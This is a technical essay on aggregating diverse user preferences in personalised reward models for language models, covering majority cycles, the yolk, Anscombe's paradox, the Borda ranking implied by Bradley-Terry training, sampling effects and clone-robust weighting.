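Rotating all users and responses together leaves the distances between them unchanged, so a distance-based model such as PAL gives the same rewards and predicts the same choices. No amount of comparison data can therefore show which axes are correct. Two training runs could learn identical distances but place the triangle at different angles. A developer who took the coordinatewise median from each would then choose different responses for the same users, even though their preferences had not changed.

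Only rules that treat each coordinate as a separate question have this problem. The mean doesn't, because rotating the users rotates their mean with them. Majority comparisons between responses, and hence the yolk, also avoid it because they depend only on distances, which rotation doesn't change.

### Would interpretable axes help?

A developer could look for directions in the learned space that people recognise, such as detail and formality, and hold votes on those. The choice of axes would then at least be deliberate and open to debate. But more than one set of axes can make sense and be easy to understand. Until 1974, the US Congress decided spending requests one at a time. It then switched to voting on the total first and dividing it up afterwards. Gershkov and colleagues, following earlier work by John Ferejohn and Keith Krehbiel, treat this change as a 45-degree rotation of the axes.

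Recognisable directions also may not be perpendicular. Suppose the directions for length and detail meet at 60 degrees and a user's ideal point is at 0 on both. If the vote on detail settles on 2, the user wants a length of −1, because the extra detail has already moved the response partway towards greater length. Preferences are no longer separable, so how people vote on one dimension depends on what they expect from the vote on the other.

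A statistical convention, such as using the directions along which users vary most, would make the result reproducible, but it wouldn't show that users regard those directions as separate questions. A richer model could learn something about the axes if users weighted the same underlying dimensions differently, because rotating the axes would then change its predictions. A model that uses plain distance assumes that users don't differ in this way.

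Gershkov and colleagues suggest choosing the axes that minimise the voters' total squared distance from the result. The mean gives the lowest possible total, which in the triangle is 18.7. The original axes give 24, at (2, 0), and turning them by 45 degrees gives 20, at (2, 2), which removes most of the avoidable loss. For large populations whose positions on the two issues are independent and follow the same log-concave distribution, they prove that a 45-degree rotation achieves at least 88% of the best possible result. Even badly chosen axes achieve at least half, meaning that the total squared distance is at most twice the minimum.

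These limits on how bad the outcome can be are useful, but they apply only to totals. The results at 30 and 60 degrees have the same total squared distance, yet A and B would still disagree strongly about which to use.

With three or more dimensions, voting on each one separately can produce a response that every user likes less than some other response, even if the axes are clear and separable. Suppose the axes measure humour, sources and warnings, and three users each want one unit of a different feature and none of the others. Their ideal points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each feature loses its vote two to one, so the result is (0, 0, 0), which is 1 unit from every user's ideal point. A response with a third of a unit of each feature is about 0.82 units from each ideal point, so all three users prefer it.

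### Voting prompt by prompt

Different prompts are already separate issues, so a developer doesn't have to choose how to rotate the axes. Suppose five users decide whether a model should add a warning to its answers about medicines, investments and legal disputes. With Y for a warning and N for none, their views on the three topics, in that order, are YNN, NYN, NNY, YYY and YYY.

On each prompt, three of the five users want the warning, so separate votes produce YYY. But the first three users each disagree with that policy on two of the three prompts. If they care equally about all the prompts, they prefer NNN, which they disagree with on only one. A majority would therefore prefer no warnings at all to the policy that majorities chose one prompt at a time. This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

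NNN in turn loses to YNN by three votes to two, because a majority wants the medicines warning. YNN loses to YYN by the same margin, and YYN loses to YYY. Since YYY loses to NNN, the four policies form a majority cycle. *Equilibria in a Hypercube Spatial Voting Model* (2024) proves that when two candidates compete over yes-or-no issues like these, the only possible equilibrium is for both to adopt the policy that separate referendums would produce. Here that policy is YYY, which loses to NNN, so there is no equilibrium.

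Majorities can disagree in this way because they contain different people. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that often no single majority agrees on all the issues. In the example, only two of the five users agree with all three decisions.

The problem cannot arise if at least three-quarters of users support the winning side on every prompt. On the prompts where a rival policy departs from the winning side, the average user then disagrees with the winning side at most a quarter of the time. Users who like the rival at least as much must disagree with the winning side on at least half of those prompts, so they can make up at most half of all users, and the rival cannot win a majority. The majorities in the example were only 60%, below this threshold.

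A developer who tests changes one prompt at a time would never discover the problem, because each test would confirm that a majority wants the warning. Even a rival policy that differed on two prompts could not win, because at least as many users agree with the majority on both prompts as disagree with it on both. To find the problem, the developer would have to ask users to compare whole policies, which is much harder than comparing two answers.

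Prompts can also be logically connected. Suppose three users consider whether a question is dangerous, whether the model should refuse dangerous questions, and whether it should refuse this one. The first user answers yes to everything. The second thinks the question is dangerous but opposes refusing such questions, and the third supports refusing dangerous questions but thinks this one is harmless. By two votes to one each time, they decide that the question is dangerous and that the model should refuse dangerous questions, but that it should not refuse this one.

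*The Condorcet set* studies a way to avoid such contradictions: people vote on the propositions one at a time, and earlier decisions can force later ones. The outcome is always consistent, but it can depend on the order of the votes. If the three users vote on the two general questions first, the model must refuse. If they vote on the particular case first, the model must answer, and they must give up one of the general principles that a majority supports.

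## Do learned preference spaces satisfy the assumptions of the theorems?

The theorems assume exact ideal points and a response at every point in the preference space. A developer has only a fitted model, whose formula might not use distance and whose user positions are estimated from a few comparisons each. A language model can also produce responses at only some of the points. Some of these differences barely matter, but others can make a divided population appear to agree on a winner.

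### Distances and dot products

Many reward models that adapt to individual users don't compute a distance. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a network that turns each response into a list of features $\phi(x)$. Each user $i$ has a list of weights $w_i$, and the reward is the dot product of the two:

$$r_i(x) = w_i \cdot \phi(x).$$

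The two kinds of model are closely related. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$-|a_i - f(x)|^2 = 2a_i \cdot f(x) - |f(x)|^2 - |a_i|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in comparisons. A distance-based reward is therefore a linear reward with one extra feature, $|f(x)|^2$, which has a weight of −1 for every user. If $f(x)$ has length 1 for every response, this feature cancels too, and distances and dot products rank the responses identically.

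PAL's angle-based version, which Chen and colleagues call Model B, is of this kind because it scales its vectors to a standard length. It also lets a user's ideal point depend on the prompt, so the same users can have a large yolk for one prompt and a small one for another.

When response vectors vary in length, a linear reward has no ideal point. A user with a positive weight on detail always wants more of it. If detail is the only feature and most users like it, the most detailed response available wins a majority vote.

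With two features, majorities can cycle. Suppose three users weight detail and formality by (1, 1), (−2, 1) and (1, −2).

- The first and third users prefer a response at (1, 0) to one at (0, 0).
- The first and second prefer (1, 1) to (1, 0).
- The second and third prefer (0, 0) to (1, 1).

These votes depend only on the direction from one response to the other, so dividing all the coordinates by 1,000 changes none of them. The same cycle can therefore appear among nearly identical responses anywhere on the map. Under distance-based rewards, users agree that a sufficiently remote response would be better if it were closer to them. No change in any direction would please all three of these users, so no limits like the yolk's apply here.

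Fixing the length of the responses removes one dimension. In two dimensions, responses of length 1 form a circle. If all the users' directions fit within less than half of the circle, the median user's direction beats every other response on it. The line that separates the supporters of two responses passes through the circle's centre, so it cuts the users' arc at most once. Everyone on at least one side of the median user therefore votes with the median user. Three users spaced evenly around the circle have no median, and their majority votes can cycle.

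Some models have no fixed geometry. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train one network to summarise a user's comparisons as a list of numbers, and another to compute a reward from that list and the response. The users who prefer one response to another then need not lie on one side of a flat surface, so the yolk can't be used to predict their votes. McKelvey's 1979 theorem can still apply, because it requires only continuous preferences that differ between users in every small region. The prediction that majorities can cycle therefore rests on weaker assumptions than the limits on how far the cycles lead.

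### Responses a model can produce

Some points on the map may have no text near them, so a language model couldn't write a response there. The three votes that led to (6.9, 5.3), a response all three users disliked, passed through (2, −1.2) and (−2.1, 0.85). If detail and formality can't fall below zero, neither of those responses exists, and this sequence of votes couldn't happen.

The three drafts in the earlier cycle, at (0.5, 1), (3, 0) and (2.5, 3), have no negative coordinates, so the cycle among them remains. Limits on what a model can write can restrict how far a series of majority votes moves the chosen response without preventing cycles.

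Limiting the available responses to a straight line prevents majority cycles. Each user's favourite point on the line is the one nearest to their ideal point, so Black's theorem applies however many dimensions the map has. But a trade-off between two qualities of a text is more likely to follow a curve, and a user may prefer both ends of a curve to the middle, in which case Black's theorem does not apply. The three drafts in the cycle lie on a curve, since a circle passes through any three points that are not in a line.

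A model also learns its map from the texts that people compared. It has to extrapolate to positions far from those texts, so its prediction of a majority vote there is much less reliable than its prediction for two ordinary drafts. This is another reason not to take the longest paths in the chaos theorems literally.

### Where the model places users

PAL describes each user as a mixture of $K$ prototypes. If the map $f$ is linear, every user's ideal point lies within the shape whose corners are the mapped prototypes, and that shape has at most $K-1$ dimensions. For any response outside the smallest flat space containing this shape, every user prefers the nearest point in that space. If the model can produce responses in that space, at most $K-1$ dimensions matter for majority voting, even if the output of $f$ has 64.

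With two prototypes, all users therefore lie on a line segment. If the number of users is odd, the median user's ideal point beats every other response in the whole space. With three prototypes, the users lie in a plane, so there may be no winner.

Choosing the number of prototypes thus also means making an assumption about stability. A developer who fits two prototypes to a population with three camps may get a map that shows a clear winner when the real population has none. The guarantee also weakens if $f$ is not linear, because PAL mixes the prototypes before applying $f$, so the segment can become a curve. In most of the experiments, $f$ is a small neural network.

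Prototypes may also represent users as more clustered than they are. In one set of simulations, Chen and colleagues put every user exactly at a prototype. If users were split equally among three prototypes, the yolk would stay large however many users there were. If more than half the users were at one prototype, that prototype would win every vote.

There is little evidence on whether real users form such groups. Chen and colleagues also fitted PAL to real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. It predicted 59.3% of the choices with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. These results show no sign of distinct groups, but the researchers who collected the data had kept only annotators who agreed well enough with them.

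### How many dimensions?

Published models use more than one or two dimensions. Chen and colleagues mostly used 16 and found that varying the number from 4 to 64 made little difference for simulated users. Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. With 32 or more learned features, accuracy hardly fell as the raters became more varied. These results show how much capacity a model needs to recover disagreements that researchers built into the data, but not how many dimensions real disagreement has.

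Surveys of political opinion provide better evidence about people, although on a different subject. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) analyses a survey that asked Americans about 13 policies in January 2014. Of the 1,137 respondents, 513 answered again in late February, which made it possible to separate stable views from answers that changed.

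| Source of variation in answers | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the shared dimensions | 14% | 24% |
| Stable views on single issues | 42% | about 31% |
| Changes between the two surveys | 45% | 45% |

One dimension therefore explains about a quarter of the stable variation, and two explain less than half. A single dimension explained 55% of the variation among state legislators but 15% among citizens on the same issues. Spatial models of voting may fit politicians much better than the public, which includes most of a chatbot's users.

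Preferences about the length or tone of an answer may have fewer dimensions than opinions about gun control and taxes. If they don't, Black's theorem covers only a small part of the disagreement. But more dimensions don't by themselves make majority votes unstable, because the yolk of a centred population still shrinks as the population grows.

Learning a single reward for all users also involves a trade-off between two kinds of avoidable prediction error, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). The first occurs when a coarse representation gives different responses the same position, so the reward must score them equally. The second occurs when a finer representation separates those responses, which can expose comparisons that no single set of scores can fit. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements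 of chatbot conversations, the first error fell and the second rose as the researchers added dimensions to the representation. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

The second kind of error can occur without a majority cycle. Suppose 60% of choices favour $x$ over $y$, 60% favour $y$ over $z$, and 60% favour $x$ over $z$. The majorities consistently rank the responses $x$, $y$, $z$. But the Bradley–Terry formula can't fit all three figures, because under it the first two imply that $x$ should win 69% of the time against $z$. The experiments therefore show that single rewards fit detailed data imperfectly, but they don't show that majorities cycle.

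### Errors in users' positions

Most users provide very little data. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from two collections of real conversations, keeping only users with at least five comparisons. The median remaining user had 7 comparisons in one collection and 22 in the other.

On this benchmark, three personalised reward models, including PAL and the model by Poddar and colleagues, correctly predicted between 54% and 61% of new choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Ryan and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by selecting comparisons on which AI judges disagreed. Still, a model that predicts a user's choices this poorly can't place that user precisely in a preference space.

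Random prediction errors make it hard to identify the majority in a close vote. Suppose 55% of users prefer $x$ to $y$, and the model has a 60% chance of predicting each user's preference correctly. On average, it will predict that 51% prefer $x$. This is still a majority for $x$, but distinguishing 51% from an even split takes about 9,600 users, compared with about 400 for 55%. In a large population with a small yolk, the votes that complete a cycle tend to be close, so prediction errors can easily create or hide a cycle.

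Adding more users doesn't always make the estimated median more accurate. Suppose 60% of users are at 0 and 40% are at 1, so the true median is 0. If the model's estimates of their positions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.25, the estimated median is about 0.24, however many users there are. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 0.36, close to the mean of 0.4. The errors spread the estimated positions into the gap between the two groups, which moves the estimated median into the gap too. A response at 0.24 would lose to one at 0 by 60% to 40%.

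Missing data can also produce a false winner. Chen and colleagues suggest starting new users at the average position. If more than half the users still have no comparisons, more than half the ideal points are at that average, and a response there beats every other response in the model, whatever those users actually want. A developer should leave users without comparisons out when looking for a Condorcet winner, or at least check whether the result depends on them.

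With a fixed budget, the best way to collect comparisons may depend on whether the aim is to learn features that everybody shares or to find the median user. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on prediction error that falls to zero only if the number of raters grows, however many comparisons each rater provides. For a given number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a new rater. This may be the best way to learn shared features, but one comparison isn't enough to locate a person in the preference space, so finding the median user requires several from each user in the sample.

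*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset that comes closer to meeting both needs. It has 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who completed a median of 26 conversations. They were told to rely only on their own opinions, which avoids the artificial agreement that a strict rubric produces. Some annotators completed far more conversations than others, though, so a developer looking for a majority of people should weight each person equally.

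### When one response is better for everybody

Ideal-point models leave out qualities that all users value. Users may disagree about how formal an answer should be, but nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. Adding a shared quality term $q(x)$ to each user's reward gives

$$r_i(x) = -|a_i - x|^2 + q(x),$$

where $x$ also stands for the response's position on the map. The results below are an extension of the yolk argument made here, and no source in the literature on reward models is known to state them.

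Let $c$ be the yolk's centre and $r$ its radius. Expanding the squares shows that user $i$ prefers $x$ to $y$ when

$$|y-c|^2 - |x-c|^2 + q(x) - q(y) > 2(a_i - c)\cdot(y - x).$$

The right-hand side is $2|x-y|$ times the distance of the user's ideal point from $c$, measured in the direction from $x$ to $y$. For the median user in that direction, this distance is at most $r$, because the yolk touches every median line. It is no greater for any user on the side of the median user towards $x$. These users and the median user form a majority, so $x$ beats $y$ whenever

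$$|y-c|^2 - |x-c|^2 + q(x) - q(y) > 2r|x-y|.$$

We can give each response $x$ the score $s(x) = q(x) - |x-c|^2$, which is the reward of a user whose ideal point is the yolk's centre, $c$. Then $x$ beats $y$ if its score is higher by more than $2r$ times the distance between $x$ and $y$. This single reward can therefore predict every majority vote if $r$ is zero, and otherwise every vote except those in which the gap in scores is small relative to that distance.

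A large enough advantage in quality also guarantees a winner. Suppose $x$ is at distance $e$ from the yolk's centre. The hardest rival to beat is at distance $r$ from the centre, on the opposite side from $x$. Substituting that rival into the condition shows that $x$ beats every other response if its quality exceeds each of theirs by more than $(e+r)^2$.

For the triangle of users A, B and C, $r$ is 1.24, so a response at the yolk's centre needs a quality advantage of 1.53. A user equally far from two responses that differ this much in quality would pick the better one 82% of the time. If $r$ is 0.03, as it might be in a large centred population, an advantage of 0.001 is enough.

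When there are only a few responses to choose from, a much smaller increase in quality may be enough. In the cycle among the three drafts, $x$ loses to $z$ because B and C prefer $z$. B's squared distances from the two drafts differ by only 2, so if the quality of $x$ rises by more than 2, B switches to $x$ and $x$ becomes the Condorcet winner. The general condition would require an increase of 6.4, because it has to hold for every population with the same yolk.

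These results assume that users agree about quality and trade it off against squared distance in the same way. If some users care much more than others about sources, for example, sources are another dimension of disagreement and don't belong in $q$.

Shared standards also don't always single out one response. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines 107 prompts with three annotators each. On 79.4% of the prompts, more than one response was accepted by at least two annotators. On 19.6%, exactly one response had this much support, and on 0.9% none did. Two out of three is a small majority of a tiny sample, but the pattern is plausible. Shared standards can rule out the bad responses and still leave several good ones, and tastes then decide the vote among those.

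### How often do majorities cycle?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With at least three annotators and $n$ responses, the probability that some majority cycle exists is at least

$$1 - c_1e^{-c_2n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. (Dong and colleagues describe this probability as growing with the number of annotators, but the theorem concerns the number of responses.)

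The proof assumes that annotators draw their rankings at random, independently of one another. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In a more general version, each response has a positive weight within fixed limits. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to these weights, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked.

Under these assumptions, a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as $n$ grows, even if one response is far more popular than the rest. Suppose one response has a weight of 10 and each of 1,000 rivals has a weight of 1. An annotator prefers the popular response to any given rival ten times in eleven. With three annotators, each rival has a 2.3% chance of winning a majority against the popular response, so on average about 23 of the 1,000 rivals will do so.

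In such rankings, an annotator who loves one draft is no more likely to rank a near-copy of it highly. If users instead rank responses by their distance on a map, most rankings are impossible. Ten responses have 3,628,800 possible rankings, but users on a line with Euclidean preferences can have at most 46 of them, because the 45 midpoints between pairs of responses divide the line into 46 intervals. An odd number of such users never produces a majority cycle, however many responses there are.

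In two or more dimensions, a thousand drafts may well include a cycle, as the theorem predicts for random rankings, but the yolk restricts which drafts can belong to it. A draft that wins a majority vote can be at most $2r$ farther from the yolk's centre than the draft it beats, so the distances of three drafts in a cycle from the centre can differ by at most $4r$. If the yolk is small, a draft near the centre can't be in such a cycle with a remote one. The theorem's probability also includes cycles among drafts that all lose to the same winner. No single reward can match every majority vote in those cycles, but the developer can still choose the winner.

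For only three responses, the same paper estimates by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixes of rankings produce a majority cycle. The estimate treats every mix as equally likely, and there is no reason to expect that of real populations.

Counts of majority cycles in people's judgements of language models' text would settle the matter better than assumptions, but none seem to have been published. Counting cycles requires several people to compare the same three or more responses, and many preference datasets lack such comparisons.

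The nearest available evidence is about images. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare designs from four image models on nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony. For each criterion, five designers ranked the four designs for each of 80 prompts. No criterion produced majority cycles on more than 21.1% of prompts, the rate expected if five people ranked four designs at random. This is a weak test, because people with any shared taste should produce fewer cycles than random rankings would. With only five designers, one careless judgement can also create or remove a cycle.

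Elections have more voters. *BallotRank* (2026) finds a Condorcet winner in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections (98.7%), but in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. Some of the remaining polls have no winner because of ties rather than cycles, especially when few people vote.

The Scottish figure shows that cycles at the top can be rare even when real voters disagree. It may not apply to a model that can generate hundreds of similar drafts, because a council election has a short list of candidates, many with familiar party labels. A developer could test this by asking the same few hundred people to rank the same ten drafts for each prompt in a sample.

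### Who counts as a user?

Annotators stand in for the people who will use the model, and changing the annotators can change the winner. Users A, B and C have no Condorcet winner. If the developer recruits two more annotators who share B's ideal point, three of the five are at (4, 0), and the response at that point beats every other. Recruiting two who share A's ideal point would make the response at (0, 0) the winner instead.

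Removing unreliable annotators has similar effects. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations don't record preferences, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or understand the same question differently. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

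Ghafouri and colleagues find that the inconsistency leans in particular directions, so collecting more labels from the same sort of annotators wouldn't remove the bias. Only purely random errors would tend to cancel out in a large sample. Filtering may improve the measurement, but it may also remove a group whose views differ from the rest. A developer should at least compare the chosen response with and without the filter, and find out who has been excluded.

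A majority can even want to exclude people. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (Lageschulte and Nishimura, 2026) studies groups that vote on their own membership, knowing that the group's decision will be at the centre of its yolk. Suppose four users are at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on a line from casual to formal, and all four want no safety warnings. A fifth user is at 0 on that line and wants 2 units of warnings.

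With all five users, the yolk's centre is at 0 on the first scale and 0.62 on the second, so the response includes some warnings. Without the fifth user, the centre moves to 0 on both. The other four users are all closer to the new position, so a vote to exclude the fifth would pass four to one.

If everyone's views lie on one line and the group chooses the median, no proposal to change the membership can win a majority vote. Lageschulte and Nishimura prove that in two or more dimensions, for any rule that respects unanimous agreement, there is a population in which a majority would rather remove some of the members.

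A developer who drops annotators for disagreeing with the majority can produce the same result, even though annotators don't vote on each other's membership. The fifth user would look like an unreliable annotator, and removing them would remove the only evidence that anybody wants warnings.

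## Which response does ordinary reward training select?

A developer who trains a single reward model may never notice a majority cycle, because the model's scores always form a ranking, possibly with ties. In the earlier cycle among three drafts, $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$, each by two users to one. If every user always picks the closer draft and the developer collects each comparison equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is two to one.

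Three users who choose at random would also produce equal scores. A developer who looks only at the scores therefore can't tell a cycle from indifference, though the pairwise counts would show the difference.

The three-way tie is also fragile. It depends on how often the developer shows each draft to annotators.

### Why training ranks responses by Borda score

Let $D(z)$ be the probability of drawing response $z$ for a comparison, and let $P(x,z)$ be the share of choices that favour $x$ over $z$, with $P(x,x)=\tfrac12$. The Borda score of $x$, its average win rate against a randomly drawn response, is then

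$$B(x)=\sum_z D(z)\,P(x,z).$$

Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from $D$, has unlimited data, and lets the model give each response any score at all. Training then minimises

$$L(r)=-\sum_{x,z} D(x)D(z)\,P(x,z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(z)\big).$$

The proof that the resulting scores follow the Borda ranking takes three steps.

1. Differentiating the loss with respect to $r(x)$ gives $D(x)\sum_z D(z)\big[\sigma(r(x)-r(z))-P(x,z)\big]$.
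2. At the minimum this derivative is zero, so $\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(r(x)-r(z))=B(x)$. In other words, the model predicts each response's average win rate correctly, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.
3. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(x)$ for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and vice versa.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step back to Zermelo's work on chess players. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the result to language models whose annotators want different things. It adds a small penalty for large scores, because a response that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same ranking applies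 to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that adjusts the language model from comparisons without a separate reward model.

The Borda winner need not be the majority winner, even on a line. Suppose three users have ideal points at 0 and two at 1.2, and the available responses are at 0, 1 and 2. The response at 0 is the median user's favourite, and it beats each of the others three to two. But all five users prefer the response at 1 to the response at 2. With equal sampling, the response at 1 therefore has a higher Borda score (0.63) than the response at 0 (0.57), and training ranks it first.

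No user likes the response at 2 best, but including it keeps the response at 0 from ranking first. Black's theorem guarantees a majority winner here, but ordinary training isn't designed to find it.

### The power to choose comparisons

In the example on the line, the response at 0 ranks first only if the response at 2 makes up less than a fifth of the draws. The developer's sampling matters even more in a majority cycle. For the three drafts,

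$$B(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac16\big(D(y)-D(z)\big),$$

and the formulas for $y$ and $z$ follow the same pattern round the cycle. A draft gains when the developer often samples the draft it beats and rarely samples the one that beats it.

If the developer draws $y$ half the time and $x$ and $z$ a quarter of the time each, the Borda scores are 0.542 for $x$, 0.500 for $y$ and 0.458 for $z$. The fitted rewards are about 0.17, 0 and −0.17, so the model predicts that 58% of users prefer $x$ to $z$, but only a third do. Oversampling $z$ instead would put $y$ first, and oversampling $x$ would put $z$ first. More data wouldn't help, because these scores already assume unlimited data.

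The next stage of training can magnify the effect of a reward gap as small as 0.17. In the standard idealised account, which Halpern and colleagues set out, the trained model gives response $x$ with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r(x)}$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly the developer pushes the model towards high rewards. If the model starts out equally likely to give each draft and $\beta$ is 10, it gives $x$ about 82% of the time after training. It gives $z$ 3% of the time, although two of the three users prefer $z$ to $x$.

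Whoever chooses the comparisons therefore has a power like that of an agenda setter in a committee. It is easier to use in one respect, because it requires only a change in how often each draft appears, not a particular order of votes. It is also more limited, because a response that every user prefers to another gets the higher Borda score however the developer samples. Any user who would choose the worse response over a third one would also choose the better response over that third one. An agenda setter could lead the three users to (6.9, 5.3), which they all dislike, but no sampling scheme could rank a draft there above $x$, $y$ or $z$.

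A very small change in how often each response is sampled can change the winner, even without a majority cycle. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, one type of user gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type gives them 3, 9 and 4. When the first two responses appear equally often, raising the share of the third from 2% to 4% moves the first ahead of the second. The first two are almost tied when compared directly, so their order depends on how often each is preferred to the third.

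This can happen without anyone intending it. *Aggregation* warns that annotation systems may oversample some kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones, and so change the voting rule that training applies. If the comparisons come from the model's own drafts, each kind of response is weighted by how often the model already produces it, so a response that beats its most common draft has an advantage.

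Many developers replace annotators' individual choices with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that training then follows a different voting rule, named after Arthur Copeland, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win. A Condorcet winner then has the highest average win rate under any sampling scheme, because it wins every comparison with another response. But if there is a cycle, majority labels make the scores more sensitive to sampling. When $y$ is drawn half the time, the scores for $x$, $y$ and $z$ spread out to 0.625, 0.500 and 0.375.

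### Near-duplicate responses

A developer can unintentionally change the sampling by adding a paraphrase. Suppose the menu contains $x$, $y$, $z$ and a reworded copy of $y$ that every user likes as much as the original. If the four texts are drawn equally often, half the draws are one of the two versions of $y$. This moves $x$ into first place because it now has two texts to beat, while $y$ gains nothing from its copy.

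Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of a few common answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, require that adding a response very close to an existing one should barely change any reward. They prove that standard training does not meet this requirement, and they propose weighting each response by how much of the response space it represents.

The weight of a response is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In one example, the space is a unit square and the responses are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the two similar responses share the remaining 0.42. Training multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of both responses. The resulting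 rewards rank responses by a Borda score that uses these weights instead of the sampling frequencies.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward on the original data, but descriptions of art got the highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted version gave roughly the same rewards both times. The experiment shows that near-duplicates can change what a reward model scores highest, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built the imbalance into the data.

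The weights depend on what we count as the whole space, and in a majority cycle this choice can decide the winner. The table applies four sets of weights to the three drafts, which are located at (0.5, 1), (3, 0) and (2.5, 3).

| Weighting of comparison responses | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Half on $y$ | **0.542** | 0.500 | 0.458 |
| By area, in the square from 0 to 4 on both axes | 0.452 | **0.533** | 0.515 |
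| By area, in the smallest upright rectangle containing the drafts | 0.479 | 0.489 | **0.532** |

Both boundaries are reasonable, since the square fits tightly around the users' ideal points and the rectangle fits tightly around the drafts. Weighting by area usefully stops paraphrases from changing the result, but it lets the developer influence the result through the choice of boundary instead of through sampling. Stretching one axis of the map could have a similar effect.

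### Averaging users' rewards

A spatial reward model has a separate reward for each user, so the developer doesn't have to pool everyone's comparisons into one score. The developer can average the users' rewards instead. If $\bar a$ is the mean of the $n$ ideal points, then with squared distance

$$\frac1n\sum_i|a_i-x|^2=|x-\bar a|^2+\frac1n\sum_i|a_i-\bar a|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so the response with the highest average reward is the one nearest to the mean ideal point, in any number of dimensions.

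For users A, B and C the mean is (2, 1.33). Its squared distances to $x$, $y$ and $z$ are 2.36, 2.78 and 3.03, so averaging selects $x$. B and C both prefer $z$ to $x$, so a majority vote between those two drafts would reverse the choice. Like pooled training, averaging picks a winner despite the cycle, but its choice depends on how far each user is from each draft. Once the model has learned the map, sampling a draft more often or adding paraphrases of it doesn't change the result.

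In a large population spread symmetrically around a centre, the mean and the yolk's centre are nearly the same point, so averaging and majority voting usually select the same response. They select different responses when users form clusters or a minority is far from everyone else.

### Can one user's reward be compared with another's?

Averaging assumes that a unit of reward means the same thing for every user. In the running example, multiplying all of B's rewards by 1.2 makes $y$ the best draft on average, and multiplying all of C's by 1.25 instead makes $z$ the best. Neither change affects which draft any user prefers.

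Comparison data carry some information about scale, since under the Bradley–Terry formula a user who chooses more consistently has larger reward gaps. But consistency doesn't measure how much the user has at stake. Someone who cares a great deal but answers carelessly will seem to have weaker preferences than someone who cares little and answers carefully. A model that uses plain squared distance for everybody assumes that all users have the same scale, so it doesn't estimate separate ones.

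Shirali and colleagues argue that the average is nevertheless the natural target. Adding a constant to all of one user's rewards changes none of that user's choices, so no data can reveal the constant, and a sound way of combining rewards shouldn't depend on it. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the users' rewards (plus a constant) meet this requirement. Giving users unequal weights would need a special justification.

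The test rules out, for example, choosing the response that is best for its worst-off user. In the running example that rule selects $x$, whose lowest reward is −13.25, from B. If we add 5 to all of A's rewards, the rule selects $z$, although A would still make exactly the same choices. (A spatial reward model hides the problem by giving every user a reward of zero at their ideal point. Comparisons can't show that users would be equally happy there.)

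This is a good argument against rules that depend on arbitrary constants, but it doesn't show that the scales are comparable. Shirali and colleagues assume that the same formula converts reward gaps into choices for every type of user. If each user's scale were as arbitrary as the constant, the average would fail the same kind of test.

Even under the assumption, anonymous comparisons aren't enough to recover the average reward. Suppose two of three users pick $x$ over $y$ 80% of the time, and the third does so 1% of the time. In the pooled data, $x$ wins 54% of comparisons. The first two users each have a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of $x$, but the third has a gap of 4.60 in favour of $y$, so the average reward favours $y$ by 0.61. If all three users instead picked $x$ 54% of the time, the pooled data would be identical, but the average would favour $x$. Procaccia and colleagues prove that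 for any training method and any limit on the error, there is a population of two users for which the error exceeds that limit, even with unlimited data.

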